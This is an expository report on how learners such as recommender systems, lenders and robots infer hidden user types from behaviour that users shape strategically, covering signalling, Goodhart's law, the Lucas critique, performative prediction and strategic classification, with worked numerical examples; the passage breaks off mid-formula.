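# Inferring What Users Are Like from Behaviour They Choose Strategically

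## What the learner sees and why users change it

A music streaming service uses the songs its listeners play, skip and rate to infer what they like and choose what to play next. Many listeners know this. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a listener who skips a guilty pleasure, a song they enjoy, because they fear that playing it would fill their feed with similar songs. A service that takes the skip at face value will wrongly conclude that the listener dislikes the song.

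The same difficulty arises wherever someone infers what people are like from what they do and then acts on the inference. Banks read credit histories, shops read browsing histories before they set a price, and search engines read the text of websites whose owners want to rank higher. The *learner* is the party that draws the inference, and the user's *type* is the hidden characteristic it wants to know, such as how much a listener likes 1980s pop or how likely a borrower is to repay. Economists have studied the problem since the 1970s, mostly under the name signalling. Computer scientists came to it later and call one version strategic classification.

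### The feedback loop

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models the exchange as a repeated game between one user and one platform, the learner. The learner first commits to a rule that turns its current beliefs about the user into recommendations. The user finds out the rule, then commits to a way of responding. In each round, the learner shows an item, the user clicks or ignores it, and the learner revises its beliefs, which determine the next item.

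In the model, the user knows the rule perfectly, but real users guess at it from experience and act on the guess whether or not it is right.

A learner does not consider every possible user. It starts from a *hypothesis class*, the set of user models among which it chooses. In the simplest example that Cen, Ilyas and Mądry give, the class has three members: a viewer who watches only horror films, a viewer who watches only comedies, and a viewer who watches both equally. Each model carries a weight. After every response, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each model by the probability which that model gave to the response, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

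new weight of model *i* ∝ old weight of model *i* × *q̂ᵢ*(*B* | *Z*)

Here *Z* is the film on offer, *B* is what the user did, and *q̂ᵢ*(*B* | *Z*) is the probability of that reaction under model *i*.

Suppose a viewer loves horror and also likes two or three comedies. *Sincere behaviour* is what a user would do if behaviour had no effect on later treatment. For this viewer, it means clicking on every film they like. But the horror-only model gives a click on a comedy a probability of zero, so the first such click rules that model out. The learner then settles on the model of a viewer who likes everything, and half the feed becomes comedy. The viewer gets a better feed through *strategic behaviour*, which a user chooses partly for its effect on what the learner will believe and do. If the viewer doesn't click on the comedies, the learner settles on the horror-only model and shows horror almost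 all the time.

A *naive learner* treats all behaviour as sincere, and would infer from the second record that this viewer dislikes every comedy. The learner in the example is also *misspecified*: its hypothesis class does not contain the process that generates the data, since none of the three models describes a horror lover who also likes a few comedies. An inference is *consistent* if it converges to the truth as data accumulate, as the share of heads in repeated tosses converges to the coin's true bias. A misspecified learner has no guarantee of consistency, and here another thousand sincere clicks from the horror lover would only increase its confidence in the wrong model.

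### The exogeneity assumption

Most recommendation systems rely on *exogeneity*, the assumption that a user's reaction depends on the item shown and not on the algorithm that chose it. If someone skips a video on YouTube, exogeneity implies that they would have skipped it under any other algorithm, so the skip is evidence only about the video and the person's taste for it.

In the formal version that Cen and colleagues use, a sincere user shown item *Z* picks the behaviour *B* with the highest immediate payoff *U*(*Z*, *B*), without considering the algorithm. A strategic user maximises the expected sum of payoffs over *T* rounds, where later items depend on earlier behaviour through the algorithm, or through what the user believes the algorithm to be. The two users act alike when there is only one round, but over several rounds the strategic user also considers the algorithm, so the same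 person with the same tastes may react differently to the same song on two services.

Cen and colleagues point out that when a platform tries a new algorithm, users may click "like" more often because they like the new recommendations less and want to push the algorithm towards something else. A platform that sees the extra clicks would usually conclude, wrongly in this case, that users prefer the new recommendations. Switching to a signal that users have not thought about helps only for a while. A platform that distrusts its "like" button can measure how long people linger on each post, but Cen and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that users who learn of this will start to manage their scrolling.

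Exogenous data can also mislead. A person who watches junk videos every evening and regrets it every morning may behave the same way under every algorithm, without considering later recommendations. The clicks are sincere but poor evidence of what this person wants on reflection. This problem is separate from strategic behaviour, though a learner may well face both at once.

### When costly behaviour reveals type

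Strategic behaviour can still be evidence of what users are like, depending largely on who finds it easy. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) analysed this for an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. He distinguished *indices* such as age, which applicants cannot alter, from *signals* such as education, which they can alter with money or effort. By this definition, nearly everything in a platform's click log is a signal.

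In Spence's example, applicants in the low group are worth 1 to the employer and those in the high group are worth 2. Education adds nothing to their productivity. Reaching education level *y* costs an applicant *y* in the low group and *y*/2 in the high group, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays each applicant what it expects them to be worth, and it believes that anyone with education of at least *y\** is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1.

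At these wages, education short of *y\** or beyond it brings no extra pay, so each applicant chooses either *y\** or none. A low-group applicant gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, so chooses none if *y\** is above 1. A high-group applicant gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, so chooses *y\** if it is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. The employer's belief is then correct, and experience keeps confirming it. Although every applicant is responding to the employer's rule, the employer still identifies each applicant's type.

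The result depends on higher types finding each additional unit of the signal less burdensome. Economists call this condition *single crossing* because the trade-off curves of two types then cross only once. If education were equally burdensome for both groups, any threshold worth reaching for one would be worth reaching for the other. They would make the same choice, or *pool*, and an observer could not tell them apart by their education.

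Single crossing makes separation possible but does not guarantee it. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would cost the low group too little to keep it out, and three would cost the high group more than the extra pay. Pooling can also happen when the costs do differ. Suppose the employer pays the average wage to everyone without education and reserves the top wage for people who clear a threshold so high that nobody finds it worth reaching. The employer then never meets anyone who has reached it, so it gets no data that could contradict its belief about such people. A platform has the same problem with any behaviour that its own rule deters.

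Accurate sorting can also leave every applicant worse off. With equal numbers in the two groups and no signalling, every applicant would earn 1.5. When education separates the groups, the low group earns 1 and the high group keeps less than 1.5 after paying for its education.

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, take single crossing as their benchmark and then consider people who differ in two hidden ways at once. Websites, for example, differ both in how relevant they are to a query and in how able and willing their owners are to do search engine optimisation. The search engine is meant to estimate only relevance, but a site may look good for either reason, and the search engine can no longer separate the two. Most of the cases that trouble platforms are probably closer to this than to Spence's two cleanly separated groups.

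### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Two economists described the general problem in the mid-1970s, with governments and central banks as the learners. Central banks had begun setting monetary targets early in the decade, and each tended to target the measure of the money supply that had so far had the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of the relationships between measures of money and incomes had broken down, and the worst failures were among the targeted measures. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that year that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

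Goodhart made the remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. The bank's *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* dates the meeting to July 1975 and the printed volume to 1976. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the line as a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The Reserve Bank paper *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* cites some firmer evidence from 1985 work by Andersen, who compared several developed economies and found that in each country the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Other writers have since formalised the law.

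Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) gives an argument for why the pattern Goodhart described occurs. Econometric models estimate relationships between quantities such as inflation and output. Those relationships summarise many people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy people expect. When the policy changes, people decide differently, and the estimated relationships change as a result.

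Lucas's treatment of inflation shows how this can fool a careful statistician. In a simplified form of one of the equations,

output = trend + *a* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where *a* is positive. Firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for higher demand for their own goods. Over a period in which expected inflation stays put, the data show a dependable link between higher inflation and higher output. A government that tries to exploit the link by raising inflation permanently will raise expected inflation as well. The bracket returns to zero on average and the extra output does not last.

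Lucas accepted that the models of the day forecast well in the short term, but argued that this was no evidence that they could compare policies. Similarly, a recommender system may predict tomorrow's clicks very well under today's algorithm but be unable to predict reliably the clicks that another algorithm would produce. Lucas also concluded that governments can hope to predict how people will respond only if the governments follow rules that people understand. This is awkward for a platform, because keeping its rule secret is the obvious defence against gaming.

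In his own account of Goodhart's law, Goodhart treats the Lucas critique as the law's core but applies the law more widely. Authorities that set themselves a target want to be seen to hit it, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others to claim success.

### Three motives

People shape their data for different reasons. Some want a benefit they do not qualify for. Frankel and Kartik mention shoppers who browse like people with little to spend, borrowers who open or close accounts to raise their credit scores, and merchants who pay for fake reviews. These users gain by making the learner's decision worse.

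Others want *to hide something*. In the survey that Cen and colleagues attached to a music-player experiment, one participant made embarrassing searches only in incognito mode, for fear of the ads that would follow. Another "liked" things they disliked on YouTube and left the room with videos still playing, so that the algorithm could not profile them accurately.

A third group wants *to help the learner serve them better*. One participant hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved punk and wanted more of it. Another kept several YouTube accounts so that a link from a friend would not affect their recommendations. The listener with the guilty pleasure also belongs in this group, because they send the service a false report so that it will get their feed right.

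Helpers resort to this because sincere behaviour would mislead the learner. Its models may be too coarse, as they were for the horror lover. It may not account for circumstances, as when a shopper needs something for a special occasion this week but does not want to be shown formal wear for a month. It may also give too much weight to a single click.

Whether preventing strategic behaviour helps depends on users' motives. A lender that stops applicants from gaming their scores makes better loans. A music service that stopped users from clicking strategically to improve their recommendations could leave everyone worse off, because their insincere thumbs-up gave it accurate information about what to play next. The motive is seldom clear from the data, since a skip looks the same whether the user dislikes the song, is embarrassed by it or wants a better feed.

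### Four views of what the learner should do

One view is that the learner should keep treating behaviour as sincere, since this is simple and the resulting errors may be tolerable. A second is that it should model how users respond to its rule and account for that response when it interprets their behaviour and when it chooses the rule. A third, represented by Frankel and Kartik, is that the learner should make strategic behaviour less rewarding, for instance by committing to give manipulable data less weight than the data seem to deserve. A fourth is that clicks and viewing time do not measure preference even when users are sincere, so the learner should look for other evidence of what people want.

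## The case for treating behaviour as sincere

A naive learner, which treats behaviour as sincere, will misread the horror fan who ignores a comedy and the listener who skips a guilty pleasure. But allowing for strategic behaviour requires a theory of how people behave strategically, and a wrong theory may do more damage than none. A learner that is retrained often may also adapt to shifts in its data without identifying their cause. And most users probably do little to manage what a platform infers about them.

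### Literal and pedagogic readings

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) applies the argument about wrong theories to robots that infer what a person wants from what the person does. In one example, the robot knows that walking on pavement is fine but not whether walking on grass is. A *literal* human behaves sincerely and just goes where they are going, so if grass is fine they are as likely to cross it as to keep to the pavement. A *pedagogic* human is strategic, but in a helpful way. They act partly to teach the robot, so if grass is fine they always cross it to show the robot that it is.

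Suppose that a robot starts with even odds on whether grass is off limits, then sees someone keep to the pavement. A *literal robot* assumes that the person isn't trying to teach it anything, and raises its probability that grass is off limits to 2/3. A *pedagogic robot* assumes that the person is teaching, and becomes certain that grass is off limits, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. The literal robot's conclusion is too weak if the person was teaching, and the pedagogic robot's is far too strong if the person was just out for a walk.

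Milli and Dragan prove that the second kind of mismatch is never the less harmful one. They write *U*(*H*, *R*) for the payoff when human *H* meets robot *R*, and assume that both parties share this payoff. It could be the accuracy of the robot's inference or the value of what the robot then does. There are two humans and two robots:

- *H*₀ is the literal human.
- *R*₀, the literal robot, does as well as any robot can with *H*₀.
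- *H*₁, the pedagogic human, has adjusted to *R*₀ and does at least as well with it as *H*₀ does.
- *R*₁, the pedagogic robot, does as well as any robot can with *H*₁.

The payoffs then always have the same order:

*U*(*H*₁, *R*₁) ≥ *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. *R*₁ is the best robot for *H*₁, so *R*₀ cannot do better with that human.
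2. *H*₁ does at least as well with *R*₀ as *H*₀ does, by definition.
3. *R*₀ is the best robot for *H*₀, so *R*₁ cannot do better with that human.

This works even if the human teaches imperfectly, as long as their attempts to teach the literal robot do not backfire.

A designer who has no idea which human will turn up, and who wants to limit the damage, should therefore build the literal robot. At worst it gets *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀), while the pedagogic robot can end up with *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁). This is a statement about worst cases, though. If a share *p* of people teach, the pedagogic robot is better on average whenever

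*p* × [*U*(*H*₁, *R*₁) − *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀)] > (1 − *p*) × [*U*(*H*₀, *R*₀) − *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁)]

The ranking shows that neither bracket is negative, but not how large either one is. That depends on how people actually behave.

### The test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan took their data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, who recruited 60 people through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each participant moved through grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either harmless or lost the participant 2 points when stepped on, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned money only for their own points. The others learned that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. This teaching group was more likely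 to visit several harmless colours and to loop over harmless tiles, apparently to show that those tiles were safe.

Both robots then tried to infer from the demonstrations which of the eight sets of rules was in force. As the ranking predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when both watched people who were teaching. That difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that literal reading is better with teachers, only that the pedagogic robot's expected advantage did not appear. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one.

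The fault therefore lay in the model of how people teach, even though its settings were those that best matched these same demonstrations. The model failed partly because people varied. The literal model better described 89.7% of the literal group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the teaching group. In a simulation with that mixture of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. Even at 90%, however, the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. This is perhaps the most uncomfortable finding for anyone who wants to model strategic users, because the task was tiny and the researchers knew exactly who had a reason to teach.

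A more accurate model of people does not always improve what a robot infers from their behaviour. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which each action could be partly literal and partly pedagogic. It predicted the demonstrations far better but did not improve the robot's guesses about the rules.

They give a small example of how this can happen, which also works for a platform with two types of user. Three users are of type A and six are of type B, and each does one of three things:

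| | Click | Skip | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (3 users) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Type B (6 users) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1's probabilities for type B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2's probabilities for type B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The two models make the same predictions for type A. Model 1 gives the correct probabilities for type B, and the nine observations are four times as probable under it as under model 2. The learner then infers types from behaviour, starting from even odds. Clicks and shares reveal the type under either model, so only the three skips are in doubt. Model 1 gives each type a probability of 1/2 for each skip, so the joint probability of the true types is 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives type B a probability of 2/3 for each skip. Two of the three skips came from type B, so the joint probability is 4/27, or about 0.148. Model 2 is therefore better for inferring types, although it predicts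 behaviour less well.

The learner in this example also wrongly starts from even odds, although type B is twice as common, and model 2's mistake about behaviour happens to offset this error. With the right starting odds, the true types would get a joint probability of about 0.148 under model 1 and 0.128 under model 2, so model 1, the better predictor, would also be better at inference. Better prediction reliably means better inference only if the learner's other assumptions are sound, and a platform can seldom be sure that they are.

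Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier for people to teach, which may mean making them simpler. The same could apply to recommender systems. The punk fan who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated got more punk because the service treated the thumbs-up as sincere. A service that tried to work out what such a user meant might have ruined a signal that already worked.

### Retraining until the data settle

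Reading behaviour literally would still be a poor policy if users kept changing their behaviour and the learner kept interpreting it by an old rule, but in practice learners retrain. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when retraining is enough in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For instance, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

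Write *θ* for the parameters of the learner's model and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that appears while that model is in use. The loss *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) measures how badly the model does on a data point *Z*. Each round of retraining picks the model that would have done best on the data that the last model produced:

*θₜ₊₁* = the *θ* that minimises the average of *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) over data *Z* drawn from *D*(*θₜ*)

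A *stable point* is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged. It is a fixed point of retraining, a rule that is optimal for the data generated while that same rule is in use. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions:

- **Strong convexity, with constant *γ*.** The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least *γ* as the parameters move in any direction, so each set of data has one clearly best model.
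- **Joint smoothness, with constant *β*.** When the parameters or the data move a little, the slope of the loss changes by at most *β* times as much.
- **Sensitivity, with constant *ε*.** When the parameters move by some distance, the distribution of data moves by at most *ε* times that distance. The theorem measures this by the *earth mover's distance*, the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other.

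If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. The data produced by two models differ by at most *ε* times the distance between the models, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most *εβ* times that distance. Because the loss is strongly convex, the retrained models are at most *εβ*/*γ* times as far apart as the original two. If that factor is 1/2, each round at least halves the distance to the stable point, and ten rounds shrink it about a thousandfold.

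This result is attractive for a naive learner because it requires no theory of users' motives or of how hard it is for them to change their behaviour. It requires only that users react mildly enough. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), adds that the learner converges even if its hypothesis class does not contain the truth.

The conditions are demanding, though, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of them is not met. In their simplest example, a learner predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. If the learner predicts 0, the outcome is 1. Retraining then moves the prediction to 1, the outcome becomes 0, and the next retraining moves the prediction back to 0. This cycle never ends because no stable point exists.

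They also simulated a bank, using real data on 18,357 borrowers, in which applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly but never settled when they reacted strongly. Only one tested setting, *ε* = 0.01, met the theorem's condition. At that setting, applicants shift a feature by a hundredth of its standard deviation if the bank's model gives it a weight of 1. Real applicants who know how lenders score them could surely shift their features further.

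Other researchers have since relaxed the requirements. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, which converges faster and for a broader class of problems. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits neural networks better. For plain retraining, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that there is still no guarantee of convergence without all three original conditions.

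### Why a stable point may not be a good one

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces. Another model might do even better on the data it would produce, but retraining does not search for such a model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose a learner predicts that an event will happen with probability 1/2 + *θ* in one group of people and 1/2 − *θ* in another group of equal size. The true probabilities are 1/2 + *μ* + *εθ* and 1/2 − *μ* − *εθ*, so a larger *θ* makes the groups differ more. Predictions match the true probabilities at the stable point, *θ* = *μ*/(1 − *ε*), but the average squared error is lowest at *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). If *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2, the stable learner correctly predicts 75% for the first group. The learner with the lowest error predicts 83% when the true probability is 77%, because exaggerating pushes the true probabilities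 towards 0 and 1, where outcomes are easier to predict.

A learner that retrains would not stay at the better point, because a less extreme prediction fits the data there better. Staying requires *commitment*, the ability to announce a rule and keep to it even when another would fit the resulting data better. Lacking commitment may do little harm. If *L* is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data, Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point is within 2*Lε*/*γ* of the model with the lowest loss. So retraining does well when users react little, which is also when strategic behaviour matters least.

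Retraining has a more basic limit in a recommender system. The bank eventually finds out who defaulted and can correct its model, but a film service never observes a viewer's taste, only more clicks, so retraining can only improve its forecast of clicks. Retraining on the horror fan's clicks, for example, will never reveal the comedies that this viewer likes but ignores. A defender of the naive learner might answer that the viewer still gets a good feed, and that this may be all that matters for a service that only chooses films.

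### How strategic users are likely to be

Both the literal reading and the retraining theorem look better if users react only a little. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, a research agenda from Google, write that strategic behaviour by users, if it exists at all, "is likely to be relatively limited". Most people shown a few items will pick the one they like best, with some noise. Users have limited patience for calculation and will rarely think through how a recommender system and everyone who depends on it will respond. Creators and sellers have more to gain, so Boutilier and colleagues expect most strategic behaviour to come from them. They expect users' strategic behaviour to often be fairly cooperative, such as promoting a favourite artist, and think users who can tell a system directly what they want will have less reason to manipulate it.

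Boutilier and colleagues, however, define strategic behaviour more narrowly than this report does. For them, behaviour is strategic if it anticipates what other agents will do. Their example is a listener who plays a track without much liking it so that the service will offer better tracks by the same artist. They count this as ordinary planning if the listener believes the service is trying to please them or follows a fixed rule. It becomes strategic only if the listener thinks the service is pushing its own agenda and tries to stop it. By that standard, neither the punk fan nor the listener with the guilty pleasure is clearly strategic, though both give a naive learner false information about a song.

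So the prediction that strategic behaviour is rare does not imply that clicks are mostly sincere. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that users may try to influence their later recommendations. Their prediction is also not based on measurement, and surveys and laboratory experiments give some reason to doubt it. Their stronger argument for the naive learner may be that clicks are already unreliable for other reasons. People click on whatever is at the top of a list, follow what is popular, and respond to how a choice is framed. If these errors are larger than those caused by strategic behaviour, a platform might reasonably deal with them first.

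### Misreporting to a learner with the same goal

Users can have a reason to mislead a learner even when its only aim is to serve them well, as Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) show in *The Model Selection Curse*. Their learner is a statistician who tries to choose the best action for a user. The statistician estimates from a sample of other people how a personal characteristic affects what people want, asks the user about that characteristic, and acts on the answer.

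A statistician who used many characteristics with little data would mistake noise for real effects. A common remedy is LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. It shrinks every coefficient towards zero and drops weak predictors. A simpler penalty adds a fixed amount for each predictor included, which drops the weak ones without shrinking the coefficients of the rest.

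As an example of the curse under the flat fee, suppose a service decides how many jazz tracks to put in a playlist. People who have visited a certain jazz website want six on average, and everyone else wants five. The service doesn't know these averages and has data on only one visitor and one non-visitor. Each observation is one track too low three times out of four and three tracks too high one time out of four, so the errors average zero. The fee is high enough that the service uses the website as a predictor only if the two observations are at least four tracks apart.

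The two observations are one track apart if they have the same error, and three apart if only the non-visitor's is too high. In either case the service drops the predictor and gives everyone the same playlist, so the user's answer makes no difference. The answer matters only if the visitor's observation is too high and the non-visitor's is too low, which makes them nine tracks and four. A visitor who tells the truth then gets nine tracks, three more than they want, while one who denies having visited gets four, two fewer than they want. Lying therefore sometimes gets a visitor closer to the number they want and never leaves them further from it.

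LASSO produces the same incentive. With a penalty that sets the same threshold of four, it keeps the five-track gap but shrinks it to one track. The honest visitor gets seven tracks and the dishonest one gets exactly six.

Eliaz and Spiegler compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. A user's answer matters only if the learner has kept the predictor, and the learner is most likely to keep it when noise has exaggerated its effect. In this one-predictor setting, the problem arises only when there is both selection and lopsided noise. If errors are symmetric around zero, honesty is always best. The problem can persist even with unlimited data if the penalty per observation stays fixed.

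With several characteristics, the curse can occur even without noise. *On incentive-compatible estimators* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2022) gives a case with three. In an illustrative version, their true effects are +1.1, −0.9 and −0.9, half of the population has each characteristic, and the learner drops any effect smaller than 1 in size. It keeps the first effect and drops the other two, although together they are larger. Their average influence goes into the baseline that the learner applies to everyone, which makes the baseline 0.9 too low for a user with none of the characteristics. If that user falsely claims the first characteristic, the prediction is only 0.2 too high.

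### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the naive learner can answer that the estimation method is at fault and that a learner can fix it without modelling users. In the 2022 setting, with equally large samples for every combination of characteristics, neither ordinary regression nor *ridge* regression, which shrinks coefficients but never drops any, gives users an incentive to lie.

Caner and Eliaz (2021), in *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning*, prove that honesty is optimal under LASSO in large samples if the penalty stays above a certain threshold. A smaller penalty lets the model fit noise, which in their account is the main reason to lie. Statisticians who choose a small penalty only to make their estimates consistent may therefore encourage false reports. In the 2018 result, a larger penalty made the curse worse, but that penalty stayed fixed per observation. The penalty in Caner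 and Eliaz falls towards zero as data accumulate and must only avoid falling too fast. The published version, *Should Humans Lie to Machines?* (Caner and Eliaz, 2024), extends the result to some nonlinear methods.

This repair assumes that the people in the learner's sample were honest, for example because they answered a survey in which they had no reason to lie. On most platforms, the sample consists of earlier users who faced the same incentives. In that case, the theorem shows only that no user gains by lying if everyone else tells the truth.

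A second reply is that the lies in these examples require knowledge that few users have. In the 2022 model, users who don't know whether each characteristic pushes the prediction up or down have no reason to misreport. Eliaz and Spiegler answer that users need not work this out themselves. They can delete their cookies, the files websites use to recognise a returning visitor, and see whether the recommendations improve. Firms could also sell them advice, as they already do to websites that want to rank higher. Even so, if users expect every cookie to have a similar effect, deleting them benefits users only when few are stored.

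A false answer can also benefit both sides. The dishonest jazz listener gets a better playlist, which is what the service wanted to provide. This agrees with the middle inequality in Milli and Dragan's ranking, by which a person who adapts to a literal learner can only raise the shared payoff. The other two inequalities require a learner that makes the best possible use of its data, which a LASSO statistician may not do. The harm comes when someone uses the false answer for another purpose. If patients deny smoking so that an automated system schedules more suitable tests, their medical records will be wrong for every doctor who reads them later.

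This argument depends on shared payoffs, which Milli and Dragan's proof assumes. Suppose a shop charges $10 to people who browse as if they were rich and $6 to everyone else. A rich shopper who learns to browse like a poor one saves $4 compared with browsing sincerely, and the shop loses $4. The middle inequality therefore fails for the shop, and the ranking gives it no reason to keep taking browsing histories at face value.

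## The case for modelling how users respond

A shop that loses $4 whenever a rich customer browses like a poor one could try to anticipate this behaviour. It would estimate how hard it is for customers to change each habit it tracks, predict how they would act under each possible pricing rule, and choose the rule that works best on the predicted behaviour. Retraining corrects a rule only after users have adapted to it, whereas this approach tries to account for their response in advance.

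### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) sets out a standard version of the problem. A learner publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person sees the rule and can spend money or effort to change the features it uses. The learner's goal is a rule that sorts people correctly after they make those changes.

Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose credit score would be 60 or more if they behaved sincerely. Raising the score costs an applicant $10 a point, and a loan is worth $100 to them, so nobody will raise their score by more than 10 points. If the lender requires a score of 60, everyone with a sincere score of 50 or more gets a loan. If it requires 70, applicants with sincere scores between 60 and 70 raise them to 70, applicants below 60 don't try, and the lender accepts exactly the people it wanted.

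This case is easy because it has one feature and everyone faces the same cost. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They also give an efficient algorithm for certain kinds of cost.

### Fitting a rule to the behaviour it will provoke

The mathematics is simpler when the learner gives each person a score or an amount of money instead of a yes or no. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, work out a method for this case. Let *x* be what a user does, such as the number of calls they make in a week, and let *n* be what they would do sincerely. The learner pays each user *α* + *βx*, and wants this to be as close as possible to *y*, the amount that suits the user's type. Changing behaviour has a cost that rises with the square of the change:

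user's payoff = *α* + *βx* − (*c*/2)(*x* − *n*)²

The user keeps changing their behaviour until one more unit costs as much as it earns. That happens when *c*(*x* − *n*) = *β*, so

*x* = *n* + *β*/*c*

A naive learner collects data before the rule is in force, when everyone does *n*, and picks the *α* and *β* that minimise the average of (*y* − *α* − *βn*)². But once the rule is in force, users will do *n* + *β*/*c*. The learner should therefore minimise the average of

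(*y* − *α* − *β*(*n* + *β*/*c*))²

Here *β* determines both how much the behaviour counts and how far users will shift it. With several behaviours, *β* becomes a list of weights and *c* becomes a matrix, which can show whether changing one behaviour makes another easier to change.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that *y* = 3*n*, and that *n* averages zero across users with a variance of 1. Half of the users cannot change their behaviour at all. The other half shift it by two units for every unit of weight, and this ability has nothing to do with *n*. A naive learner chooses a weight of 3, so the users who can respond shift by six units and add 18 to their scores. The learner can subtract 9 from everyone, but it will then be 9 too high for half of the users and 9 too low for the rest. A smaller weight reduces this error but makes less use of the real differences between people:

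| Weight | Squared error from gaming | Squared error from underusing real differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 81 | 0 | 81 |

A weight of 1 gives the lowest total of any weight. The naive learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour altogether.

Retraining does not find the best weight here. A learner that starts at 3 and refits to each new set of data moves to 0.3, then to about 2.75, and ends up alternating between roughly 2.6 and 0.4. Even a learner that starts at 1 moves to 1.5 when it refits, so it has to commit to a weight of 1 to stay there.

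Björkegren and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three behaviours. Ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 in use. Retraining still alternated between two kinds of rule after a thousand rounds. The rule that accounted for users' responses had an error of about 7 in both training and use.

Sometimes the best response to gaming is to put more weight on the behaviour being gamed. The method does this when the people who find the behaviour easy to change are also the people the learner is looking for, because the change is then evidence of their type, as education was in Spence's labour market.

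### What ridge and lasso can correct

The trouble in the example arose because some users could change the behaviour more easily than others. If everyone found it equally easy, every score would rise by the same amount and the learner could subtract it. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses cases in which the behaviour is equally hard for everyone to change and the difficulty is known. The learner fits a rule to data from people who had no reason to game it, then publishes the rule and applies it to a new group who do.

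With the quadratic cost above, each feature shifts by *β*/*c*, which adds *β*²/*c* to the prediction. Gaming a feature with a negative weight also raises the prediction, because people do less of what counts against them. If the weights are 2 and −1 and *c* is 1, gaming adds 4 + 1 = 5 to everyone's score.

This connects the bias from gaming to ridge and lasso penalties. Ridge in effect caps the sum of the squared weights. If all features are equally hard to change, the bias is that sum divided by *c*, so a tighter cap reduces the bias in proportion. Lasso caps the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum equals the bias when changes of less than one unit take almost no effort and larger ones are prohibitively hard, because everyone then shifts each feature by one unit. Penalising large weights therefore reduces the bias from gaming, even when the learner's only aim is to avoid fitting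 noise.

The penalties are only a rough correction, however. In this setting, the exact correction leaves the weights unchanged and lowers the intercept *α*, by 5 in the example. When some behaviours are easier to fake than others, lasso may also keep the wrong ones. In another simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the most predictive behaviour was also the easiest to fake, and lasso dropped the more reliable one first.

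The link between penalties and bias weakens further when costs depend on the percentage by which people exaggerate. Hennessy and Goodhart suggest financial statements as an example, since adding a million dollars to reported revenue is a small exaggeration for a large firm and a huge one for a small firm. If *a* is the amount added to a true value *x*, the cost is now

(*c*/2) × (*a*/*x*)² × *x*

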